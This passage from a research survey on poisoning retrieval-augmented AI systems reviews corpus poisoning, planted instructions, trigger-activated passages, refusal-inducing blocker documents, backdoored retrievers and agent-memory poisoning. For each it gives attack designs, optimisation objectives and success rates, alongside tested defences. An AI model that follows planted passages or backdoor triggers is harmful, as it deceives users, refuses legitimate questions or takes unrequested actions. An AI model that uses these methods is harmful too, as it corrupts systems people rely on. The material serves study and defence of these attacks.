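|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48 | 76 | 84 | 90 | 100 |
| HotpotQA | 54 | 64 | 78 | 88 | 100 |
| MS MARCO | 44 | 65 | 84 | 93 | 99 |

The main results come from the right side of this table. On Natural Questions, the retriever returned 96% of the black-box passages, so an average of 4.8 of the five passages in the prompt were planted, and the prompt rarely contained competing evidence. A single planted passage succeeded only about half the time. Xie and colleagues found something similar when they gave models one true passage and one false one.

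This also explains why retrieving more text helps defend against the attack. With 50 passages in the prompt, five of them planted, the black-box attack succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions. That rate is still high, and the longer prompt takes more compute to process.

The other defences that Zou and colleagues tried were less effective. Rewording the user's question before the search lowered black-box attack success from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. Deleting exact duplicates had no effect, because GPT-4 had worded each passage differently. Zou and colleagues also tested perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Text written by GPT-4 is fluent, so a threshold low enough to catch most planted passages also flagged a large share of clean ones. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) reports that one perplexity threshold missed every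 PoisonedRAG passage for Natural Questions, whether or not the passage began with the question.

The scoring method slightly exaggerated some of the success rates. Zou and colleagues counted a success whenever the attacker's answer appeared in the output. They therefore counted GPT-4's reply that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe and that Andrew Lloyd Webber wrote it in reality. When the researchers judged the answers themselves, GPT-4's black-box rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%, and the white-box rate of the smallest Vicuna model fell from 96% to 88%.

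Another of their questions was how old a person must be to buy a car. GPT-4 replied that the age was 13 in Kidstown and several other invented towns. The reply contains the attacker's answer, but few readers would apply it to a real car purchase.

### One passage that discredits the others

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind HIJACKRAG, argued in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that planting five passages per question takes a lot of work and is easy to notice. They had GPT-4o-mini examine the top five passages retrieved without poisoning for each of 50 Natural Questions items. Most sets contained fewer than three passages supporting the correct answer, so five planted passages easily outnumber them.

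Their attack, CorruptRAG, plants one passage per question. It keeps the question at the front of the passage, as in black-box PoisonedRAG, but changes the text that supports the false answer. That text first says that sources with the correct answer are outdated, then presents the false answer as the newer finding. In the expense example, the passage would mention the 60-day deadline in older documents and claim that the company has since cut it to ten days. Passage C, which gives the true deadline, would then look outdated.

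One version, CorruptRAG-AS, fills in a fixed template. The other, CorruptRAG-AK, has a language model rewrite the template as fluent prose, which is meant to make the false claim affect related questions too. Unlike PoisonedRAG, both require the attacker to know the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues consider this a small extra requirement because the attacker can usually ask the system for it beforehand.

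The experiments tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with a top-k of five, and limited every attack to one passage per question. The table gives the range of success rates across the four models.

| Question set | PoisonedRAG, black-box | CorruptRAG-AS | CorruptRAG-AK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52–69% | 89–97% | 85–95% |
| HotpotQA | 60–83% | 84–98% | 89–97% |
| MS MARCO | 55–69% | 85–94% | 86–96% |

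CorruptRAG-AS improved on PoisonedRAG because its passage was more likely to influence the answer once retrieved. With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, the retriever returned the PoisonedRAG passage for 99% of questions and the CorruptRAG-AS passage for 98%. Dividing each attack's success rate by its retrieval rate gives the probability that the passage influences the answer once it is in the prompt, which is about 0.70 for PoisonedRAG (0.69 / 0.99) and 0.99 for CorruptRAG-AS (0.97 / 0.98).

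The effect does not depend on any single word in the template. Removing "outdated", "incorrect", "latest" or "correct" left the success rate on Natural Questions between 91% and 94%. Retrieving up to 30 passages also made little difference.

In the hardest test, the researchers added five passages supporting the correct answer to the corpus for each question and had the system retrieve ten passages. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 69% to 14%, while CorruptRAG-AS's fell only from 97% to 80%. An operator therefore cannot rely on true passages outnumbering a false one when the generator reads them together. RobustRAG should resist this attack better because it has the model answer from each passage separately, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it.

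They tested a filter that asks a language model whether each retrieved passage contains explicit instructions. On Natural Questions, it caught 95% of planted instructions but only 10% of CorruptRAG passages, and in the CorruptRAG tests it wrongly flagged about 20% of clean passages. A CorruptRAG passage makes a false statement about the evidence but gives no instructions, so the filter misses most of them.

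The four models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) repeated CorruptRAG-AK on an ordinary RAG system with GPT-5-mini and a top-k of ten. The attack still succeeded on 81.9% of the questions that the system had answered correctly without it.

### A longer story with invented authorities

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) also plants one document per question. A language model supplies the accepted answer, invents events that seem to overturn it, and names up to 15 institutions that supposedly endorse the false answer. It then combines these into a paragraph of up to 220 words. If a test model does not give the false answer after reading the paragraph, the attacker revises the text up to twice.

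For example, one question was who played Mr Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. The correct answer is Greg Wise. The planted document acknowledges this, but it claims that researchers have found mislabelled casting records, and it lists film and literary organisations that now credit Hugh Grant. The generator answered that Grant played the role.

Lu and colleagues tested four open Llama 3 and Qwen models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For comparison, they ran CorruptRAG and AuthChain, another one-document attack that uses a chain of supporting evidence and an appeal to authority.

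| Question set | CorruptRAG-AK | AuthChain | ToxicRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 73–77% | 80–83% | 86–91% |
| HotpotQA | 55–63% | 67–70% | 74–80% |
| MS MARCO | 58–62% | 53–61% | 61–63% |

These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones, because the corpora were tiny. Lu and colleagues indexed only the clean passages linked to the target questions, which came to between 115 and 127 for Natural Questions and 200 for HotpotQA. The full corpora contain millions. They also put the planted documents for all 100 target questions into the same index, so planted text made up nearly half of the Natural Questions corpus. On average, it filled 47% of the top five results, and most of the planted passages there were about other questions. The generator therefore received far less genuine evidence than it would have in a normal system.

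MS MARCO was the most realistic of the three tests, with 9,139 clean passages. A ToxicRAG document reached the top five for only 66% of questions, compared with 88% for PoisonedRAG passages, which begin with the question. ToxicRAG's success rate was 61% to 63%, close to its 66% retrieval rate, so its documents usually worked when the retriever found them. Leaving out the question probably made them harder to find.

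The comparison between attacks is weak. Each result comes from a single run, and Lu and colleagues could not guarantee that every attack was tested on the same questions. With the same model, retriever and default settings, ToxicRAG scored 88% on Natural Questions in the main comparison and 71% in a separate test of retrievers. That 17-point difference is larger than ToxicRAG's lead over the best competing attack, which ranged from zero to 11 points. The study is good evidence that an invented account of changing knowledge can mislead small models, but not that it works better than CorruptRAG or AuthChain. Lu and colleagues tested no defences.

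### Limits of question-answering experiments

The main strength of these experiments is that they isolate the effect of the planted text. The researchers ask the same system the same question with and without that text. They also choose the wrong answer in advance, so the system is unlikely to produce it by chance. If the system gives that answer after the text is planted, the text is almost certainly the cause.

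The size of the effect is less certain. With 100 questions, a measured success rate of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Gaps of a few points between models or attacks may therefore be noise.

Success rates are also higher when the attacker knows the question. In Korn's comparison, CorruptRAG-AK passages, which begin with the target question, reached the top ten almost every time, while ordinary false passages with no text added for retrieval did so about 61.5% of the time. Knowing the exact wording matters less, since rewording the questions lowered black-box PoisonedRAG's success by only 6 to 12 points, but the attacker still has to guess what users will ask about.

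Several newer attacks still start from chosen questions but drop other assumptions. In *RefineRAG* (2026), the attacker has no access to the target system and practises on public models instead. In *Confundo* (2026), the attacker also does not know how the system processes documents. In *MIRAGE* (2025), the attacker has no chosen questions, so they invent likely ones and use them to write a single document, which is then tested on real questions that played no part in writing it.

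Success is easy to count when the answers are short and factual, but experiments limited to such answers don't test other aims, such as hidden advertising or slanted answers. Even short answers can be hard to score. Korn removed 229 questions because the supposedly wrong answer was also valid.

In PoisonedRAG's standard test, the planted passages were usually the only passages in the prompt, and the generator had instructions to answer from them or say that it did not know. A model that gave the false answer was therefore doing what the developer had asked. Korn similarly argues that such tests do not measure whether a model can reason about conflicting evidence. CorruptRAG's results are more informative on this point because its tests included genuine passages.

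All eight generators tested in PoisonedRAG date from 2023 or earlier, so its success rates are not estimates for current systems. But newer models are also vulnerable to planted false facts. Korn found this weakness in GPT-5-mini, and Jeripity Venkata found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a single false sentence almost every time when they had no other text to read.

Finally, the researchers put the planted text in the index themselves. A real attacker has to get a document past any moderation and keep it in place until the system collects it. The system may then split the document and separate the copied question from the false answer. A 90% success rate applies only once the whole passage is in the index and a user asks the targeted question.

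## Experiments that plant instructions, triggers and refusals

Unlike a false fact, an instruction planted in a passage does not have to relate to the user's question. In 2024, several research teams used such instructions to make RAG systems print a chosen sentence, advertise a product, insult the user or refuse to answer. Some teams also tampered with the retriever so that a particular word or topic in a question made it retrieve text they had chosen.

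### HijackRAG

Zhang and colleagues designed HijackRAG to replace the system's answer completely. For example, an employee might ask about the deadline for travel expense claims and receive a message about something else. Each planted passage has three parts:

- The retrieval part gets the passage into the top-k. The black-box attacker copies the target question here, as in PoisonedRAG.
- The diverting part draws the generator away from the user's question.
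- The instructing part states the output that the attacker wants.

The researchers removed parts of the passage to measure what each contributed. They also tested an ordinary prompt injection adapted for RAG. The table gives the success rates on Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B as the generator.

| Planted text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All three parts | 91% |
| Ordinary prompt injection, adapted for RAG | 60% |
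| Without the diverting part | 23% |
| Without the retrieval part | 0% |

Without the retrieval part, the passage had nothing in common with the question, so it was unlikely to reach the top-k. PoisonedRAG's false answers often worked even without the copied question because they shared its subject. Removing the diverting part should not have affected retrieval much, so the drop from 91% to 23% probably means that the generator received the instruction but usually did not follow it.

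The white-box version, which uses the retriever's parameters to adjust the retrieval part, succeeded on only 80% of questions. The copied question already matches the user's question almost perfectly, so the adjustment could barely improve retrieval. It also optimizes only the similarity score, and the word changes that raise the score probably make the passage harder for the generator to follow. Both the 91% and the 80% match the paper's results for a version of Contriever fine-tuned on search data, although the default retriever described in the paper is the original Contriever.

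Zhang and colleagues found that the attack also transferred between retrievers. This fits the design of the black-box version, since any good retriever will give a high score to a copy of the question. The researchers also tested HijackRAG on 100 untargeted questions from each dataset, and the attack never succeeded.

They tried two defences, rewording the question before the search and retrieving more passages, and concluded that neither was sufficient. Their retrieval scores for the second defence are easy to misread. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of retrieved passages that are planted) with recall (the share of planted passages that the system retrieves). If the attacker plants five passages and the system retrieves all five among ten, precision is 0.5 and recall is 1, so

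F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.67.

With a top-k of five, F1 would be 1, so the score falls by a third even though every planted passage still reaches the generator.

An attack counted as successful when a fixed test phrase appeared in the output. The system would almost never print that phrase by chance, so the count is reliable. But a user would notice it at once, and a model that prints it may still refuse to write something harmful.

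### Links and advertisements

In *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Clop and Teglia (2024) tested instructions that an attacker could profit from. The instructions were to add a link to the answer, advertise a food delivery service, or replace the answer with a notice about technical problems. They placed each instruction among nine ordinary documents, at every possible position, and varied how forcefully they worded it.

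With the best combination of position and wording for each model, the success rate was 91% for Llama 3 and 27% for Vicuna. Success rates fell as the instruction moved down the list of documents. More forceful wording helped when the instruction came first, but slightly milder wording tended to work better elsewhere.

They then attacked complete systems, targeting every question about a topic instead of one known question. They had ChatGPT write passages about Alzheimer's disease or nutrition and added an instruction to each. With Llama 3 and a top-k of five, the attack on Alzheimer's questions succeeded 86% of the time in a medical corpus of 3,633 documents and 61% of the time in one of more than five million. The attack on nutrition questions succeeded 25% of the time in both corpora.

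The retriever returned a planted passage at exactly these rates, so Llama 3 followed the instruction almost every time it received such a passage, and retrieval limited the attack. Nearly all questions about Alzheimer's disease contain the word "Alzheimer's", which makes them easy to match, but questions about nutrition share no such word.

### Phantom and its triggers

In *Phantom*, Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024) built an attack that activates only when a question contains a trigger, a single word or name such as Netflix or LeBron James. It then works whatever the rest of the question is about. The attacker needs to plant one passage and does not change any weights.

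To make the retriever return the passage only when the trigger is present, the attacker collects questions x₁ to x_n that do not contain the trigger t. They then search for a passage a that maximises

(1/n) Σᵢ [ sim(d(a), q(xᵢ ⊕ t)) − sim(d(a), q(xᵢ)) ],

where d and q again give the embeddings of a passage and a question, ⊕ joins two texts, and sim measures similarity. The first term rewards similarity to the questions with the trigger added, and the second penalises similarity to the same questions without it. Zhong and colleagues rewarded similarity alone, so their passages appeared for questions of many kinds.

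Passages made by repeating the trigger many times never reached the top five, because the retriever responds to the meaning of the whole text. The optimised text has to be fairly long. With "Xbox" as the trigger, the passage missed the top five for 82% of questions when this text had 32 tokens, but for 4% when it had 128.

Not every word works as a trigger. Chaudhari and colleagues tried 198 triggers taken from real search queries, and the attack succeeded more than once for only about half of them. A trigger has to move a question's embedding far enough that one passage can match the questions containing the trigger without matching other questions.

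The passage also contains a command stating the behaviour the attacker wants. If the generator does not follow the command, the attacker adds more text and adjusts it using the generator's gradients until the answer is likely to begin with a chosen phrase. This step requires white-box access to the generator as well as the retriever.

The main tests used the Contriever retriever, a top-k of five and, for each trigger, 25 real questions that contained it. The researchers ran each test three times. The table gives the range across three triggers for each behaviour.

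| Behaviour | Gemma 2B | Vicuna 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, without the attack | 51–52% | 13–33% | 49–57% | 7–19% |
| Refusal, with the attack | 87–93% | 88–100% | 67–85% | 75–93% |
| Hostile opinion, without the attack | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hostile opinion, with the attack | 80–91% | 81–89% | 83–84% | 85–96% |

The refusal rates overstate the attack's effect on the Gemma models, which already refused about half the questions. When the trigger was "Spotify", the attack raised Gemma 7B's refusal rate only from 57% to 67%. The hostile opinions are better evidence, because no model produced them without the attack.

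Some behaviours took the attacker more work to induce than others. A plain command was enough to make all four models refuse to answer. It also made Gemma 2B and Llama 3 give hostile opinions, but Vicuna and Gemma 7B did so consistently only after the researchers added optimised text, which raised the attack's success rate on those two models by almost 40 percentage points on average.

Harmful behaviour was harder to produce. Vicuna insulted the user in 52% of cases and Llama 3 made death threats in 28%, and neither did so without the optimised text. HijackRAG's success with a harmless phrase may therefore not carry over to harmful output.

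Phantom could also expose private text. Vicuna models copied large parts of the retrieved passages, while Llama 3 and Gemma were more resistant. In a test where Llama 3 could send email, the attack made it use the email function in 64% of cases, although the user had not asked it to.

The attack was weaker when the researchers had no access to the generator's parameters. With only a plain command in the passage, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 51% to 68% of questions and GPT-4 refused 11% to 25%. The choice of retriever mattered even more. A passage optimised for Contriever reached the top five only 16% of the time with a fine-tuned version of Contriever, and never with two other retrievers, DPR and ANCE. Yet a passage optimised on MS MARCO reached the top five every time in a test on Natural Questions. The attacker therefore needs to know the retriever, but possibly not the corpus.

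Chaudhari and colleagues also attacked Chat with RTX, an NVIDIA application that runs RAG on a user's own computer. They knew which generator it used but not which retriever. After they planted one document, a question mentioning Xbox produced a hostile reply. In a second test, they loaded emails from the energy company Enron and used "credit" as the trigger, and the application printed the emails it had retrieved. These were individual demonstrations, so they do not give a success rate. The researchers reported the attack to NVIDIA.

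### Blocker documents

A false refusal is hard for users to recognise because language models often decline to answer, and a refusal contains no claim to check. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, studied what they call blocker documents, which make a system refuse one particular question. For example, a business owner might add one to a review site to stop an assistant from reporting bad reviews.

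Phantom's main tests assumed that the attacker knew both the retriever and the generator, but an attacker using a blocker needs to know neither. This attacker can query the system, add one document and edit it repeatedly. The clean passages that would answer the question mostly stay in the prompt, so the blocker has to work despite them.

Each blocker begins with a copy of the question, which got it into the top five more than 97% of the time. None of the blockers appeared for any other question in the tests. Shafran and colleagues compared three ways of writing the rest:

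- an explicit instruction to ignore the other passages and give a set refusal;
- text written by GPT-4 Turbo to make the question seem unanswerable, for instance by claiming that the details are uncertain;
- text found by trial and error, which contains no instruction and reads as gibberish.

The trial-and-error search starts with 50 placeholder tokens. At each step, the attacker picks one position at random and tries 32 different tokens there, asking the system the question each time. The attacker keeps the version whose answer is closest in meaning to a chosen refusal, as measured by embeddings. The search stops when the system answers that it does not know, after 100 steps without improvement, or after 1,000 steps in total.

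The researchers counted a question as blocked if the system answered it before they added the document but not afterwards, even if the original answer was wrong. They tried to cause three kinds of refusal, each with a different excuse. The table gives the range of success rates across six open models, tested on questions from Natural Questions with the Contriever retriever.

| Excuse for refusing | Explicit instruction | Text by GPT-4 Turbo | Trial and error |
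|---|---|---|---|
| Too little information | 73–87% | 20–53% | 34–67% |
| The answer could be harmful | 21–82% | 11–33% | 42–73% |
| The answer could be misleading | 22–61% | 8–39% | 35–67% |

Explicit instructions worked best when the excuse for refusing was a lack of information. The trial-and-error method depended less on the excuse. It blocked 28% to 73% of questions across all the datasets, retrievers and models in the main tests. Shafran and colleagues also checked that the refusals came from the blocker's content, not just from the loss of the clean passage it displaced.

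The trial-and-error method would be difficult to use on a real system. A search took 160 steps on average, or roughly 5,000 questions for one blocker. Each trial also requires the system to index a new version of the document. If the operator updated the index once a day, 5,000 trials would take almost 14 years. *Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG*, a later paper, argues more broadly that an operator can use simple measures, such as freezing the corpus, to defeat attacks that depend on knowing the question.

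An attacker could avoid the repeated edits by practising on a different system, but blockers transfer poorly. A blocker made for one of the six open models worked on another at most 19% of the time. On eight larger or proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the highest rate was 13%. The researchers also ran the search directly on larger models, using ten questions, which is too few to rank the models. They blocked three questions on GPT-4o mini, one on GPT-4o and three on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

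Shafran and colleagues suggest that a model trained to withhold dangerous answers is easier to push into withholding harmless ones. Among the three 7-billion-parameter models compared, Llama 2 had the best score for avoiding toxic output on one standard benchmark and was also the most vulnerable to blockers. Three models are weak evidence of a general pattern, but the result shows that a model with a good safety score can still have a high risk of false refusals.

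Several defences worked against the trial-and-error blockers:

- Perplexity separated them clearly from ordinary text, with an average of 291 for blockers and 16 for clean documents. An attacker could try to avoid this by searching for more natural wording.
- Rewording the question reduced success to between 2% and 16%. It also stopped the system from answering some questions that it had answered in their original wording.
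- Retrieving more passages helped less. Raising the top-k from five to ten lowered success from 66% to 51% with Llama 2 and from 39% to 26% with Vicuna.

The researchers also tested two methods of training a generator to ignore instructions in retrieved text. The results are relevant to HijackRAG too, because a blocker with an explicit instruction is structured much like a HijackRAG passage. One method, StruQ, reduced the success rate of explicit instructions from 40–65% to 10–15% on Llama 3 8B and from 55–70% to 20–25% on Mistral 7B. On the older Llama 7B, it did not reduce the success rate with either of the two excuses that allow a comparison. StruQ often made trial-and-error blockers more successful, raising their success rate on Mistral from 25–35% to 50–65%.

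A second method, SecAlign, also trains the model away from the responses an attacker wants. It reduced the success rate of explicit instructions to between 0% and 10%, and that of trial-and-error blockers to between 5% and 20%. These tests used only 20 questions, so each question accounts for five percentage points. Shafran and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may ignore legitimate instructions.

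### Backdoors in the retriever

An attacker who controls the retriever's training can make the retriever give their passage a high score whenever a trigger appears, even if the passage would not score well by itself. Only the retriever's weights change, so an operator who inspects the generator will find nothing wrong.

In an early version of this attack, Long and colleagues poisoned the retriever's training data so that it returned the attacker's passages for questions containing a trigger and normal results for other questions (*Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers*, 2024). The trigger was a grammatical error, which a user could easily make by accident.

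These attacks exploit the way developers normally train retrievers. For each training question x, the developer supplies a relevant passage z⁺ and several irrelevant ones, and adjusts the weights to reduce

−log [ exp(s(x, z⁺)) / Σ_z exp(s(x, z)) ],

where s is the similarity score and the sum runs over the relevant passage and the irrelevant ones. The loss falls as z⁺ scores higher than the other passages. The attacker adds training pairs in which x contains the trigger and z⁺ is the poisoned passage, so ordinary training creates the backdoor.

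In *TrojanRAG* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2024), the attacker publishes a trained retriever and its corpus, then waits for developers to adopt them. To prepare the attack, the attacker chooses triggers, which can be rare strings of letters or everyday phrases such as "Can you tell me?", and has a language model write passages that support the attacker's chosen answers. During training, the attacker links different triggers to different kinds of question, such as those beginning with "who" or "where", and each trigger to one fixed answer. This keeps the backdoors in the retriever from interfering with one another.

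The table shows Cheng and colleagues' results on Natural Questions with rare strings as triggers. Each figure is the percentage of responses that exactly match the attacker's answer or, for ordinary questions, the correct answer.

| Generator | Attacker's answer, clean retriever | Attacker's answer, backdoored retriever | Correct answer, clean retriever | Correct answer, backdoored retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
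| Vicuna | 5.0 | 90.0 | 42.0 | 39.3 |
| Llama 2 | 1.5 | 89.5 | 40.8 | 36.8 |
| ChatGLM | 57.0 | 83.5 | 43.5 | 40.4 |
| Gemma | 2.5 | 76.5 | 50.5 | 49.4 |

ChatGLM gave the attacker's answer to 57% of the questions even with a clean retriever, so the backdoor explains much less of its result than of the other models' results. Everyday phrases worked about as well as rare strings as triggers, with success rates of 84% to 89%, so a user could activate the attack by phrasing a question politely. With the rare strings, accuracy on ordinary questions fell by at most four percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook.

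The researchers also used the backdoor to get harmful answers to harmful requests. Across five models, GPT-4 judged 29% to 92% of the responses harmful when the attacker's trigger was present, compared with fewer than 10% when the researchers made such requests directly. Cheng and colleagues suggest detecting the attack by looking for unusual clusters of embeddings in a corpus before connecting it to a generator, but they did not test this.

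TrojanRAG requires a developer to adopt both a retriever and a corpus from the attacker. Clop and Teglia's backdoor requires the developer only to fine-tune an existing retriever on the attacker's dataset and add one poisoned document to the corpus. The fine-tuning changes how the retriever embeds questions but not how it embeds documents, so it embeds questions about the chosen topic closer to the poisoned document.

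The backdoored retriever solved the retrieval problem that had limited the planted passages, ranking the poisoned document first for at least 97% of questions on the topic. The table compares the success rates of the two attacks on complete systems with a top-k of five, first in the medical corpus and then in the larger general one.

| Topic and generator | Planted passages only | Backdoored retriever |
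|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease, Llama 3 | 86%, 61% | 99%, 100% |
| Alzheimer's disease, Mistral | 86%, 61% | 100%, 100% |
| Alzheimer's disease, Vicuna | 32%, 37% | 35%, 78% |
| Nutrition, Llama 3 | 25%, 25% | 96%, 100% |
| Nutrition, Mistral | 20%, 25% | 93%, 99% |
| Nutrition, Vicuna | 18%, 23% | 84%, 90% |

The backdoor made the most difference for nutrition, where planted passages had rarely reached the generator before. It helped least with Vicuna on Alzheimer's questions in the medical corpus, where the retriever returned the poisoned document every time but Vicuna usually did not follow the instruction to add a link.

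Ordinary tests of the retriever would not reveal this backdoor either. In the medical corpus, the top result was relevant for 48% of ordinary questions before fine-tuning, 52% after clean fine-tuning, and 51% or 52% after poisoned fine-tuning, depending on the version. In the general corpus, the figure was 82% in every case. A developer would see the retriever improve or stay the same and have no reason to suspect the dataset.

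### Retriever attacks that leave the corpus alone

The 2024 attacks still needed a poisoned passage in the corpus, which the operator could find and delete. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) removed that requirement in *Backdoor in the Loop*. Their attacker supplies only a backdoored retriever, which the victim uses with a trusted corpus and an unmodified search agent (a model that can search several times before answering). Each search combines the user's original question with the agent's latest query, so a trigger in the question is present in every search.

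One version of the attack trains the retriever to return irrelevant passages when a question contains the trigger. The researchers tested three triggers, "author", "how" and "##", with two retrievers on HotpotQA and TriviaQA. They scored answers from 0 to 100 with F1, which here measures word overlap between the system's answer and the correct one. The trigger lowered the score by 19 to 31 points, while scores on questions without a trigger stayed within two points of the original retriever's.

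The trigger, the word "author", worked even when it occurred naturally in a question. On 90 real questions containing it, scores were 14 to 35 points lower with the backdoored retriever than with the original one.

A second version makes the retriever return one existing document, whatever the agent searches for. The researchers chose an article about Pavia Cathedral. When the trigger was present, the article appeared in the top three results in every search round for at least 99.8% of questions. The agents searched about one extra round on average, but their answers were still much worse. An attacker could use this method to promote a genuine page, but not to add a false claim or an instruction that the corpus did not already contain.

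A third version keeps the agent searching. The researchers used records of earlier searches to learn which passages tended to appear just before an agent stopped, then trained the retriever to favour other passages. At the strongest setting, the trigger increased the number of searches by 78% to 88% and the time taken by 80% to 126%. Scores also fell by 24 to 29 points, so the operator would pay more for worse answers to these questions.

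The backdoor survived attempts to remove it. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored retriever on clean data for 5 to 30 epochs (complete passes through the data). In some tests, they first deleted the smallest 30% of its weights. In the results they highlight, the trigger still lowered scores by 29 to 30 points on HotpotQA and 23 to 24 on TriviaQA. They also tried a method developed for image models, which adds a second backdoor and then trains it away. This removed the new backdoor but left the original working.

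An operator who finds such a backdoor would therefore do better to replace the retriever than to retrain it. The operator would then have to embed the whole corpus again, because embeddings from different retrievers are not comparable. Deleting suspicious documents would not help, since the corpus was clean to begin with.

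## Experiments on agents, stored memory and long conversations

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a search or sending an email, reads the result and then chooses again. Many agents also save notes on what they have done and retrieve them later. A poisoned passage can therefore redirect an agent's next search, remain in memory after the conversation ends, or lead to an action such as a payment.

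### Diverting a search with several steps

In round t, a search agent with the user's question Q produces a reasoning step r_t and a search query q_t. Xu and colleagues write this as

(r_t, q_t) = π(Q, h_{t−1}),

where π is the model and h_{t−1} is everything it has reasoned, searched for and retrieved so far. A poisoned passage retrieved in one round becomes part of h, so it can change the next query and therefore what the retriever returns. The loop also gives the agent a chance to recover, because it can ignore a passage that looks irrelevant and search again.

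Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *KidnapRAG*, designed an attack that prevents this recovery by leading the agent away one search at a time. The attacker cannot see the model, its instructions or the retriever, but can publish documents that the system will index. The attacker also asks the target question beforehand and reads the search queries and reasoning steps that the system displays, as some commercial research assistants do. The attack uses documents with three roles:

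- Bait documents match the searches that the agent makes for the target question. They claim that the question rests on a mistake and send the agent to look up an invented subject.
- Linking documents are about that subject. Each gives a reason to continue and names the next search.
- The final document supplies the attacker's answer.

In the expense example, the bait might claim that finding the deadline requires first looking up a policy code, which does not exist. Since no genuine document mentions the code, none competes with the attacker's documents in the searches that follow. The attacker writes new bait for each question but can reuse the other documents.

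The researchers tested four models on three sets of questions that each require several facts to answer. The attacker's answer was always the same harmful response, which the researchers withheld from the paper. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Correct on HotpotQA, no attack | Correct on HotpotQA, attacked | Attack success, HotpotQA | Attack success, MuSiQue | Attack success, 2WikiMultihopQA |
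|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68 | 20 | 39 | 66 | 54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75 | 20 | 64 | 78 | 62 |
| QwQ 32B | 71 | 35 | 51 | 57 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 68 | 46 | 23 | 53 | 39 |

PoisonedRAG succeeded on 0% to 10% of questions in the same tests, far below its results on ordinary RAG. Part of the gap exists because the target changed from a plausible wrong answer to a harmful response that did not answer the question. Its passages still lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy on HotpotQA from 68% to 44%.

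The sequence of documents matters more than their content. When Choi and colleagues merged all three roles into one document, success with QwQ on HotpotQA fell from 51% to 6%. Success was 9% without the bait and 19% without the linking documents. The main results use the number of linking documents that worked best for each model. Using three for every model would have given 37%, 64%, 51% and 19% on HotpotQA, so this choice inflates the results only slightly.

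Hiding the agent's reasoning and searches from users made the attack less successful, but it still worked on 30% to 38% of questions with QwQ and 23% to 33% with DeepSeek-R1. The effect of RAGDefender, a filter that removes suspicious passages after each search, depended on the model. On HotpotQA, it cut the attack's success rate from 51% to 10% with QwQ and from 64% to 40% with Llama, but the rate rose from 39% to 47% with Qwen2.5.

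On the open web, an attacker's new page would have to compete with genuine ones, so the attacker may do better by editing a page that already ranks highly. The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that an attack called WARP was more effective when it edited such pages than when it added new ones.

### Planting records in an agent's memory

An agent's memory is a corpus it helps to write. It often consists of earlier requests, each stored with the steps the agent took in response. When a new request arrives, the agent retrieves the most similar records and uses them as examples. A poisoned record can therefore lead the agent to take a harmful action even if the record contains no false facts or instructions.

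In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) planted malicious records directly in an agent's memory. They assumed that the attacker can write to this memory and knows the embedding model. Each record pairs an ordinary request containing a trigger phrase with a harmful action, such as making a self-driving car stop suddenly.

Unlike in Phantom, the attacker optimises the trigger itself, looking for a phrase t that minimises

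−(1/(Nn)) Σⱼ Σᵢ ‖E(xᵢ ⊕ t) − cⱼ‖ + (λ/n) Σᵢ ‖E(xᵢ ⊕ t) − Ē(t)‖,

where

- x₁ to x_n are sample requests, and ⊕ adds the trigger to each;
- E gives the embedding of a text;
- c₁ to c_N are the centres of groups of clean records;
- Ē(t) is the average embedding of the sample requests with the trigger added;
- λ sets the balance between the two parts.

The term with the minus sign moves requests containing the trigger away from the clean records, and the term with λ pulls those requests close together. The planted records also contain the trigger, so they lie in the same otherwise empty region and become the nearest matches. The search for a trigger also favours phrases that read naturally and make the harmful action more likely.

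The researchers tested three agents: Agent-Driver, which plans for a self-driving car; a ReAct agent, which answered questions using Wikipedia passages; and EHRAgent, which works with electronic health records. They ran each agent with two language models, GPT-3.5 and a Llama 3 model, and paired each model with two types of retriever. The table gives the range across those four combinations.

| Agent | Records in memory | Planted records | All retrieved records poisoned | Harmful outcome | Change in normal accuracy (points) |
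|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Driver | 23,000 | 20 (0.09%) | 78–84% | 55–60% | −0.7 to +0.4 |
| ReAct | 10,000 | 4 (0.04%) | 58–67% | 59–73% | −4.0 to 0 |
| EHRAgent | 700 | 2 (0.3%) | 97–100% | 54–69% | −0.1 to +3.3 |

The paper's abstract reports an average attack success rate above 80%, but that figure measures only success at retrieval. The harmful outcome occurred in 62.6% of tests on average, and normal accuracy fell by 0.74 points.

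Even 62.6% may overestimate the attack's effect. With Llama 3 and one of the retrievers, EHRAgent took the attacker's chosen action in only 8% of cases where retrieval succeeded, yet the harmful outcome occurred in 69% of tests. That agent answered 33% of requests correctly before the attack, so its own mistakes may have caused some of these outcomes. Chen and colleagues do not report how often the same outcomes occur without an attack.

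The trigger is the main practical obstacle, because an ordinary user has little reason to type anything close to an optimised phrase. The user's wording need not be exact, since rewording the trigger lowered success by at most about eight points. The attack is more realistic when the attacker writes the request or can alter it before it reaches the agent.

### Making the agent write the record

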